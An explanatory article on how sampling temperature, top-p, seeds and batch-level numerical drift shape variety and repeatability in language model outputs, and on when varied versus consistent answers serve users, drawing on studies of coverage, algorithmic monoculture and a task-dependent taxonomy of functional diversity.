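# Should language model outputs be varied or deterministic? How the right level depends on the task and the user

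## What varies in a model's output, and what temperature does

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If a person asks it the same question twice, the answers may be identical, or they may differ in phrasing, substance or both. Developers who build a service on the model can influence how much the answers differ, mainly by setting a number called the temperature. A common view is that factual questions call for little variety, while stories and other creative work call for a lot.

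Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) treated this view as background knowledge in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, writing that "it is known that using higher temperature sampling gives more creative responses" and that lower temperatures give more accurate ones. They called setting a different temperature for each task "common wisdom", and noted that commercial guides recommended a low setting for analytical work and a setting near 1 for creative work. Two of their test prompts show where the view is most plausible. Their system, which selects a temperature for each prompt, used 0 for a request for the capital of Guinea-Bissau and 1 for a request for a short story about a bitter rivalry.

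According to the claim, the temperature setting affects how much a model's answers vary, and that variation affects creativity and accuracy. The way a model generates text shows how either connection can fail.

### From scores to a chosen token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ, at temperature *T*, the probability is

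pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text as input. A different draw early on can therefore change the rest of the response.

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, so A has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. The table gives the rest, rounded.

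| Temperature | A | B | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2.8 |

The last column gives the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same spread. It is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), so three equally likely tokens would score 3 and a single certain token would score 1. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that ecologists use entropy in a similar way to quantify biodiversity.

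If A scores one point higher than B, the odds of A against B are exp(1/T), which comes to 7.4 at temperature 0.5, 2.7 at temperature 1 and 1.6 at temperature 2. A remains more likely than B at every temperature. How much the odds change depends on the gap between the scores. If A led by ten points, the odds would be about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1 and still 148 to 1 at temperature 2. The same temperature can therefore give plenty of variety on one prompt and almost none on another.

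Training sets those gaps. After the first, general phase (pretraining), post-training makes the model follow instructions and match people's preferences. It often relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses as people would. Post-training can leave the model with less variety for temperature to adjust.

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats the setting as a special case and always takes the most probable token. This method, called greedy decoding, picks each token without regard to what follows, so it can miss the most probable whole text. Suppose a text can open with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). X has two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5, and one continuation of Y has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding opens with X and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the best text that opens with Y has probability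 0.36. Finding the most probable whole text is intractable for real models.

The most probable text is not always good. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) tested OpenAI's GPT-2 with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in play to find a more probable one. The output fell into loops, in one case repeating the name of a Mexican university. Loops reinforce themselves because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. When the software sampled from the full distribution instead, the text drifted into nonsense, because tens of thousands of improbable tokens together hold enough probability that one is drawn now and then. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so these results are a poor guide to how severe such failures are now. Holtzman and colleagues also observed that repetition and blandness do less harm in translation,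 where the input tightly limits the output, than in open-ended writing, and that difference is more durable.

Their remedy was top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With *p* at 0.9 and temperature 1, A and B in the example together reach 0.91, so C drops out. A and B rescale to 0.73 and 0.27, and the effective number falls from 2.3 to 1.8. At temperature 2, A and B together reach only 0.81, so C stays in. The set is larger when the model's probabilities are more evenly spread. A developer who reports the temperature but not the top-p setting therefore leaves out part of what determines the variety.

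### Repeatable, low in variety, correct

People often call a model "deterministic" when they mean that it returns the same text every time, that its answers are much alike, or that its answers are reliable. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

A model can produce repeatable text without a low temperature. Sampling uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose whole sequence is determined by a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same weights, prompt, software and seed sample the same tokens, provided that the underlying arithmetic is also identical. A fixed seed can therefore make the output deterministic even when the temperature is 1 and the distribution contains many different answers.

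Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable text. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A shared server processes requests in batches, and its low-level routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the last digits of a request's scores can change with traffic. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks.

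In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He identified varying batch size as the main reason outputs differ at temperature 0. The prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", sent 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature 0, produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the computation routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts matched.

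That fix slows inference. In a separate test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with a better attention routine. Developers of the serving software SGLang later cut the overhead to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Processor type and processor count can also change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that outputs differed at the usual 16-bit precision but that the variation almost disappeared at 32 bits.

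Whether such drift matters depends on the use. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran three models greedily on school mathematics problems, with and without a shortcut that reuses earlier computation. The text changed on 34 to 47 percent of problems, depending on the model, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of problems went from right to wrong, and between 1.1 and 2.9 percent went from wrong to right. These changes matter to a person who asks one question and acts on the answer, even if the average is stable. Verma accordingly distinguishes three kinds of consistency: identical tokens, which an audit may require; task results that stay within a tolerance; and stable average scores.

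Lowering the temperature improves accuracy when the model already favors the right answer and reduces it when the model favors a wrong one. Suppose that A, B and C are three possible answers to a factual question. If B is right, the chance of a correct answer is 0.24 at temperature 1, 0.12 at temperature 0.5 and zero under greedy decoding. If A is right, the same changes raise the chance from 0.67 to 0.87 and then to 1. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) argues that in industrial use, a low temperature reduces variation between runs but cannot prevent false statements that stem from missing or mistaken associations in the model. The paper gives this as a reason for leaving temperature out of its trials and does not test it, but the arithmetic above supports it.

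### Where the differences lie

Two responses can differ in wording, meaning, method or final answer. Asked for 15 percent of 80, a model may multiply 80 by 0.15, or it may take a tenth of 80 and add half of that, and both methods give 12. A student learning percentages may benefit from seeing the second method, but someone working out a tip does not. Variety can therefore be useful even when a question has one right answer, and the claim that "factual questions need low variety" is ambiguous unless it specifies which kind of variety.

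The size of a change in the text also doesn't reliably predict its consequences. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support system in which a few different tokens cause the system to escalate to a human instead of looking up an order.

Temperature seems to affect wording more than meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, concluded that adjusting decoding settings "mostly affect[s] form but not meaning". Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, studied stories from six models of around seven billion parameters and found that vocabulary became more varied as temperature rose, but variety of meaning showed no consistent trend. However, they collected one story for each of many prompts and compared the stories with one another, so much of the variation in meaning came from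 the prompts. The study therefore doesn't show how much ten stories from a single prompt would differ, which is what matters to a writer who asks for alternatives.

It also matters whether variety appears within one response or across repeated requests. Suppose a service gives each parent who asks for baby names a single name, different from the one it gives the next. Each parent sees no variety, but the population as a whole sees a great deal. If a model instead gives the same ten quite different names to every parent who asks in the same words, each parent sees variety, but there is none across requests. Homogenization, the process of responses becoming alike, can therefore happen without any individual user noticing. Switching to a competitor may not help much either, because *Beyond One Output* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial repetition across models as well as within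 each one.

### Measuring the differences

Researchers usually collect several responses to one prompt, often five or ten, and measure how much they differ. The oldest measures count shared words. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) defines distinct-n as the number of unique runs of *n* words divided by the total number of such runs. Self-BLEU scores each response by the runs of words it shares with the others, then averages these scores, so a high average means that the responses are alike. *Structure Liberates* (2026) subtracts this average from one to get a word-overlap distance.

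Such measures can score two sentences that contradict each other as less varied than two that mean the same thing. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is unsafe in pregnancy" contain 12 words, seven of them unique, for a Distinct-1 score of 0.58. "She was born in Queens" and "Her birthplace is Queens" contain nine words, eight of them unique, for a score of 0.89.

Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning more closely. A separate model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two responses is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the score for a set of responses is the average distance over all pairs. A paraphrase should therefore score low, but two answers on the same subject that disagree about one crucial word may also score low.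 Tevet and Berant found that people judged variety of content substantially better than the automatic measures of the time.

The effective number can be calculated without measuring distances between responses, but someone must first decide which responses count as the same answer. In the Feynman test, the effective number for the 1,000 responses is between 13 and 80 if every distinct text counts as a separate answer. It falls to 1.05 if only the wording of the birthplace counts, because 992 responses use one wording and eight use the other. Since Queens is part of New York City, a reader who wants to know where Feynman was born might reasonably treat all the responses as the same answer, which gives exactly 1. This last standard is functional diversity, which counts only the differences a user would find meaningful for the task.

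## Theory: when several different answers are worth more than one

Suppose that a service gives each user one answer, and that every possible answer has a known score, such as the rating a reader would give it. If the model gives answer *x* with probability p(x), and that answer scores r(x), the expected score is

Σ p(x) r(x)

This is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the score of the best answer. Suppose three stories would earn ratings of 9, 7 and 4. A model that writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 earns 7.4 on average, while a model that always writes the first earns 9. Moving probability away from the best story lowers the average unless it goes to a story that ties for best. The same calculation applies to factual answers that score 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so by this argument variety is no more useful for stories than for facts.

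*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves the result for the choice of a single token. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied it to whole texts. A model that perfectly maximized its average reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They considered this a flaw in the training objective because nobody would want a model that produced only one text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They conceded that translation and summarization may be exceptions, because users may care only about the single best output. Developers often penalize a model for departing from the original model, but *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty cannot stop probability from concentrating on one strategy when its reward is far enough above the rest.

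Variety is therefore useful only for reasons that the average score doesn't measure. The most likely answer may be wrong, the user may see or test several answers, or the user's taste may be unknown. The task may also require a random outcome, such as a die roll. Finally, many people may use the same model, so that similar answers do harm that no single user notices.

### A fact the model probably gets wrong

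Suppose a model gives the right answer to a factual question with probability 0.3, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. If each answer is a single token, greedy decoding never returns the right one, and one sample at temperature 1 returns it 30 percent of the time. Five independent samples are all wrong with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so at least one is right 83 percent of the time.

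One random answer raises the user's chance of getting the right answer from zero to 30 percent only because the model tends to get this question wrong. A developer who chooses one setting for thousands of questions doesn't know which questions the model tends to get wrong. Suppose instead that the model is well calibrated, so that the probability it gives an answer matches how often such answers are right. On questions where it splits its probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three answers, always giving the first is right 50 percent of the time, while a random draw is right only 38 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). The benefit of random answers comes from having several to choose from, so uncertainty alone is no reason to give the user a single random one.

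A correct answer among several samples is useful only if someone can identify it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, from selection, which is picking out the right one. If each independent try has a chance *p* of success, coverage after *n* tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula behind the 83 percent. A programmer can find a working program by running five versions against a set of tests, and a mathematician can run five proofs through a proof checker. A person who asks for a historical date five times, with no other source, can't tell which answer is right. Taking the most common one (majority voting) would tend to select the wrong date here, and more samples would make that more likely. Disagreement among the samples is still a useful warning to look the date up, and someone who sees only the greedy answer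 doesn't get that warning.

An imperfect checker limits how much extra samples help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a checker by how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 samples in the example, it would accept about 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones. An accepted answer would therefore be right 66 percent of the time, however many samples the service draws. Running the checker again on the same answer may not help, because its verdicts are not independent and a vote among them can reinforce its mistakes.

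The 83 percent also applies to one question, not to an average over many. If a model has a 60 percent chance on half the questions in a test and no chance on the rest, its average is again 30 percent, but five samples per question cover only about 49 percent of the questions. Bay and Yearick prove that whenever difficulty varies between questions, true coverage is lower than the figure calculated from the average success rate.

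### A story for an unknown reader

Suppose a user asks for a story premise and would be happy with only one of three possible premises. Among all users, 50 percent want the first, 30 percent the second and 20 percent the third. The model has these proportions but no information about which premise a particular user wants.

| What the user receives | Share of users pleased |
|---|---|
| The most popular premise, every time | 50% |
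| One premise, drawn at random in proportions 50/30/20 | 38% |
| Three premises, each drawn independently in those proportions | 73% |
| Three different premises, side by side | 100% |

A random draw pleases fewer people than the favorite because it takes no account of who is asking. Users who want the first premise get it 50 percent of the time, those who want the second 30 percent, and those who want the third 20 percent. Weighting those chances by the size of each group gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38, compared with 0.50 for always giving the favorite. The expected-score argument therefore applies to this creative task too, with popularity as the score.

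Showing several premises changes the result, but random sampling is an inefficient way to produce them. Three independent draws are all different only 18 percent of the time. The fixed list of three satisfies every user, even if it is generated at temperature 0 and is word for word the same for all of them. Useful variety therefore doesn't require randomness, and raising the temperature adds randomness without guaranteeing useful variety.

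Developers can also train models directly to produce useful variety. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a model learned to list several possible medical diagnoses in one response. It produced nearly twice as many distinct diagnoses as a model trained to give one answer and then sampled repeatedly, and its lists contained more correct diagnoses. It also avoided much of the repeated computation that separate samples require. A doctor who wants to consider alternatives needs a list like this, but doesn't benefit if the list changes from one request to the next.

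How varied the list should be depends on what the user will do with it. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, describe a person who wants a romance film 70 percent of the time and an action film the other 30 percent. A service that maximizes the total value of the films on its list should list only romances, because each romance has a higher expected value than an action film. But a person with one free evening will watch one film, so the value of the list is the value of the film on it that they most want that evening.

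If film values follow an exponential distribution, the eighth film in the right genre adds only an eighth as much as the first. An eighth romance is worth 0.7/8, or 0.088, and a third action film is worth 0.3/3, or 0.1, so the best list of ten has seven romances and three action films. Other assumptions change the mix. If film values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, extra films in a genre soon add little, and a long list should be only about 60 percent romance. If a few films are worth far more than the rest, another romance may turn out to be one of them, and romance's share should exceed 70 percent. So even when variety is clearly useful, the right amount depends on how much another option of the same kind would add.

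The model leaves out the effort of reading the list. Comparing three complete novels takes far more work than comparing three premises. When reading takes a lot of effort, asking the user a question first may be better than offering alternatives. Peng and colleagues also assume that the user wants exactly one type of item at a time, and they caution that sameness isn't necessarily desirable just because a person can use everything on the list.

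### Rolling a die

When a user asks for a die roll, 4 is an acceptable answer, but a hundred requests should not all return 4. The expected-score argument fails here because the score depends on the whole series of answers, and there is no single best answer for the model to repeat. This is the only case in which the user wants randomness for its own sake.

Language models have done badly at choosing at random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Over 200 calls at temperature 1, it chose the first option 98 percent of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. Telling it not to pick 42 mostly shifted the concentration to 37, which then made up 52 percent of its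 answers.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some prompts, the top option's score was 14 points ahead of the next. By the softmax formula, getting 70-to-30 odds would require a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3), or about 17, and the service's maximum was 2. Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls. But on the task with three options, GPT-5.4 gave one of them almost 95 percent of the time. Both models have since had successors.

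GPT-4o could still describe the distributions it failed to sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of draws or a set of probabilities in one response, no more than 5% of the answers would have had to change to match the target distribution. A developer could therefore ask the model for the probabilities and use an ordinary random number generator to draw from them.

The same approach helps researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 public-opinion questions as each of 100 different people, then compared the results with Pew Research Center surveys. On average, 46 percent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. When GPT-4o instead estimated the distribution in one response, the figure was 22 percent.

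### Many users, one model

The remaining reason concerns people who never see each other's answers. If 1,000 writers each ask for a premise, always giving the favorite produces 1,000 copies of it. A random draw pleases fewer writers, but the group gets all three premises. Whether that helps depends on whether the writers' results compete.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how a shared tool can leave a group worse off even when it is the better choice for each member. In the paper, "algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators make independent errors, but firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms hire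 in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

The result requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one is better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. The firm that hires second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the remainder of the one its rival used.
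- The firm that hires second gets a better candidate, on average, if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

Suppose the algorithm starts out as accurate as the human evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator. Now raise the algorithm's accuracy until that firm is indifferent. If both firms use the algorithm, each gets the same expected value as it would by switching to its human evaluator while its rival kept the algorithm. By the second condition, this is less than each would get if both used human evaluators. A slight further increase in accuracy makes the algorithm the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does, but both would still be better off if neither used it.

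The conditions hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. They don't hold in the Plackett-Luce model, which chooses candidates one at a time using the softmax formula, because sharing a ranking makes no difference there. With another type of error and 15 candidates, the firm that hires second can do better by sharing.

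The loss can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it was about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, each firm's expected value was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The loss arises when the algorithm is only slightly better than the alternative. If the algorithm is much better, everyone gains from using it. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that when each firm chooses what is best for itself, the total value of the hires is at least half the best achievable. Their proof covers any number of firms but assumes that candidates' values are never negative and that each source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without the second assumption, the loss has no limit. Even with both assumptions, the guarantee allows a loss of up to half, so it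 doesn't show that monoculture is harmless.

Firms compete in hiring because only one can hire a given candidate. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) extends the argument to generated content. In its simplest example, two producers use the same tool, and each can make one of two products, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same product, they split its value. If both always make the better product, each earns 1.5, so either could gain by switching to the other product and earning 2. When both use the same strategy, neither can gain by deviating if that strategy is to make the better product with probability 4/5. The best shared strategy for society lowers that probability to 3/5.

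The total value created is 3 if both producers always make the better product. It rises to 3.6 if each makes that product with the probability that competition leads to, and to 3.8 with the probability that is best for society. If the two could agree to make one product each, the total would be 5. Competition adds variety, but less than would be best for society, and coordination works better than randomness here, just as the fixed list worked better than random draws of premises. Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to persist in competitive markets. That prediction depends on producers being able to get different enough output from their tools, and experiments on groups of users are a better guide to what happens in practice.

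When outputs don't compete, sameness may do no harm. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use a model to write problem sets. It doesn't matter if two classes get the same problems, unless one teacher publishes the solutions and students in the other class find them. Likewise, no one loses when a million people learn the same correct capital of Guinea-Bissau. But if the model's top answer is wrong, greedy decoding gives everyone the same error, and they won't discover it by comparing answers.

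### Four contexts that can conflict

These arguments depend on the developer knowing what the answers are for. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) proposes sorting tasks by purpose and asking whether variety helps or harms each one. The four words in the title stand for helpful variety, harmful variety, helpful sameness and harmful sameness.

| Context | Aim | Usually better | Typical failure |
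|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and sound reasoning | Sameness | False or inconsistent answers |
| Interactional | Usefulness and novelty for the user | Variety | Predictable, repetitive ideas |
| Societal | Fair representation of groups | Variety | Leaving groups out or stereotyping them |
| Safety | Reliable behavior under any phrasing | Sameness | A harmful answer to a reworded request |

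The table is close to the common view about facts and stories, but Dhingra allows for exceptions within each context. Two correct programs can differ in every line, so an epistemic task may tolerate variety in form while requiring the same result. Some factual questions have more than one right answer. The answer to "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" is Joe Biden or Donald Trump, depending on the date. Even when a question has only one right answer, giving the same answer every time helps only if that answer is right.

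A single request can belong to several contexts. Dhingra's example is a user who asks, "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Sticking to verified medical facts serves the epistemic aim, and always leaving out dangerous doses serves the safety aim, so both aims favor consistent answers. The interactional aim favors a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. According to Dhingra, an ideal response would keep to safe, well-supported content but vary the options it presents.

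Much of this conflict disappears if we distinguish variety within a response from variety across requests. A model could give the same carefully checked list of quite different treatments to every patient who asks. But a conflict remains over which treatments belong on the list. Including one with promising but thin evidence gives a useful option to a patient who has tried everything else, but it also lowers the standard of proof for the list.

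Conflicts also arise when developers train a model, because a change made for one purpose can affect every other use. Dhingra examines all six pairs of contexts. Leaving age and race out of a medical summary, for instance, can avoid stereotypes but also make a diagnosis less accurate. Reward models trained for safety can penalize African American English, which makes the output more uniform but disadvantages the people who speak it. Even two contexts that both favor variety may need different kinds. Fair representation requires covering many groups, while a personalized service adapts to one user and may use stereotypes to do so.

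Dhingra says that the four contexts are not exhaustive and that the framework "does not prescribe resolutions" to the conflicts it identifies. A developer can use it to see that the chronic-pain question involves three aims, but not to decide how much weight each should get or whether to list the treatment with little evidence.

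## Sorting tasks by the variety they call for, checked against human judgement

Dhingra sorts tasks by purpose, but two tasks with the same purpose can need different kinds of variety. A student with a mathematics problem may benefit from a second method, while someone who asks for the name of any Spanish-speaking country may benefit from a second country. In *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent* (2025, revised April 2026), Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore sorted requests by what should differ between two good responses. They compared their definitions with people's judgements, then used the categories to tell models what to vary.

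### Eight categories

| Category | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | The option |
| Problem with one solution | How many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the answer |
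| Problem with many solutions | Design a room that uses little energy but stays comfortable. | The solution |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements, such as plot, genre and setting |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view or perspective |

The first four categories all have answers that someone can check, but only the first fits the common view that factual questions need little variety. The other three still call for variety of some kind. For example, two solutions can both find that 196 has nine divisors, one by factoring it into 2² × 7² and multiplying (2 + 1) by (2 + 1), and the other by listing the pairs 1 × 196, 2 × 98, 4 × 49, 7 × 28 and 14 × 14.

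Jain and colleagues separate "name one country" from "roll a die" because only the die roll specifies how often each answer should come up. When a model is asked for a country, naming Mexico more often than Equatorial Guinea may not be an error.

The risk of varied outputs is most obvious for encyclopedia questions. One response about Newton can stress gravity and another calculus, but Jain and colleagues warn that a model pushed too far towards variety could misrepresent history.

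The paper's example of a question with one correct answer is which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. Mexico is the largest by population and Argentina is the largest by area, so the sorting depends heavily on how the question is interpreted. A model that always answers "Mexico" is consistent, but a geography student may have needed "Argentina".

### Counting different answers

NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, had already treated two responses as functionally different if a user would find the difference meaningful. Jain and colleagues made the definition depend on the category. For a prompt *p* in category c(p), and two responses *a* and *b*,

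d(p, a, b) = 1 if *a* and *b* differ in the way that matters for c(p), and 0 otherwise.

A person or another model has to judge whether two responses are equivalent, meaning that a user who had seen one would find the other redundant. A model acting as judge receives the prompt, both responses and the definition for the category, then outputs yes or no.

To score five responses, the judge compares all ten pairs. Jain and colleagues link each pair that the judge calls equivalent and count the resulting groups. If five gift suggestions are a bouquet, some roses, a spa day, a massage voucher and a novel, a judge might link the two kinds of flowers and the two treatments, which leaves three groups. The count ranges from 1, when all five responses are alike, to 5, when no two responses are equivalent.

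Unlike the effective number, this count ignores how common each answer is. Four identical answers and one different one count as 2, but their effective number is 1.65. Links can also form chains, so one lenient verdict can merge two groups and lower the count. If the judge equates a spa day with a massage voucher, and the voucher with a massage chair, all three fall into one group even if the judge considers the spa day and the chair different.

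### Where people agree, and where they don't

Twenty-two professional annotators compared the same 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses, 15 from each of seven categories. Jain and colleagues left out the category of problems with one solution because several annotators could not follow the mathematics. They randomly assigned annotators to judge with or without the category definitions. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking.

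So people seem to apply something like these definitions without reading them. They look for different things when comparing two stories than when comparing two country names. However, all the annotators, including those without definitions, first attended a training session with one worked example per category. Each example had a label that two of the researchers and all the judge models had agreed on. Some of the agreement between the groups may come from that session.

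Agreement also varied widely between categories, which the overall figure does not show. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among annotators on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Among annotators who had the definitions, it was 1.00 for questions with one correct answer, 0.49 for advice, 0.41 for encyclopedia questions and 0.33 for creative writing. Without the definitions, it was only 0.26 for creative writing, and the two groups' majority verdicts on stories and poems correlated at 0.61. People therefore agreed least about what counts as different in creative writing, the task for which the common view recommends the most variety. If a developer sets a target of "four different stories out of five", two readers may well disagree about whether a model has met it.

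Jain and colleagues then tested whether models could replace the annotators. They gave the definitions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared the models' judgements with those of the human majority. They made the same comparison for two measures that don't depend on the task.

| Measure | Correlation with annotators without definitions | Correlation with annotators with definitions |
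|---|---|---|
| Model judges with the taxonomy | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The judges' lead over embedding distance is clear in the first column and small in the second.

Most of that lead comes from short answers, where embedding distance can miss differences in meaning. Two sentences that name different winners of the same software award have similar embeddings. On questions with one correct answer, the judges matched the guided majority perfectly, while embedding distance scored 0.43. On encyclopedia questions, embedding distance scored 0.77 and beat all three judges, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.74. On creative writing it scored 0.66, against 0.83 for GPT-4o, 0.71 for Claude and 0.41 for Gemini. Each category has only 15 pairs, so small gaps mean little. Still, these results give no strong reason to prefer a model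 judge for long, open-ended text, and they show that the choice of judge matters a good deal there.

### Telling a model what should differ

A developer can use the taxonomy to write better instructions. In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues collected five responses to each of 344 prompts from five models. Each model first sorted the prompt into a category and then received an instruction written for that category. For a mathematics problem, the researchers told the model to use a different strategy and noted that the problem has a single correct answer. For a story, they told it to change elements such as tone, genre and point of view. For a question with one correct answer, they allowed only slight changes in wording.

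The researchers either had the model write all five responses in one reply or gave it the original prompt and then asked four times for another response. They compared both methods with a general instruction to be different and with plain sampling at several temperatures. They set top-p to 0.9 throughout, which excluded the least likely tokens even at the highest temperature.

The table shows the average number of functionally different responses out of five. "General" and "specific" refer to the version with repeated requests.

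| Category | GPT-4o, temperature 1 | GPT-4o, general | GPT-4o, specific | Claude Sonnet 4, temperature 1 | Claude Sonnet 4, general | Claude Sonnet 4, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Several correct answers | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Random choice | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
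| Problem with many solutions | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Creative writing | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Raising the temperature did little to add variety where users want it. When Jain and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 2, the number of different answers rose from 1.6 to 2.4 on questions with one correct answer, but only from 1.1 to 1.2 on requests for advice. Nearly all the single-answer questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models. GPT-4o had low confidence in many of these facts but strongly favored one answer when asked for advice, so the higher temperature mostly produced more wrong answers. The 1.6 different answers at temperature 0 also show that, on hard questions, drift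 between runs can change the answer as well as the wording.

A general request to be different caused the same kind of problem. GPT-4o gave about two answers to questions with only one correct answer, and the specific instruction reduced this to almost exactly one. Jain and colleagues present two answers as typical, but the figure varied a lot by model. Claude stayed at or below 1.6. Gemini averaged more than 2.5 at temperatures 1 and 2, but 1.3 or less when asked for different responses. The small open model Mistral 7B reached 3.8 when told to write five different responses in one reply.

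On open-ended tasks, specific instructions made the answers visibly more varied. When asked to describe cats in three words, the models kept returning variations on "Independent, graceful, affectionate" until the instruction for creative writing produced "Mischievous furniture destroyers". When asked whether cities should prioritize cars or public transit, all three commercial models favored transit every time. With the instruction for opinions, GPT-4o also said that cars should come first in cities with scattered populations. The method also increased variety on average for 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, the collection of real user queries introduced in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025).

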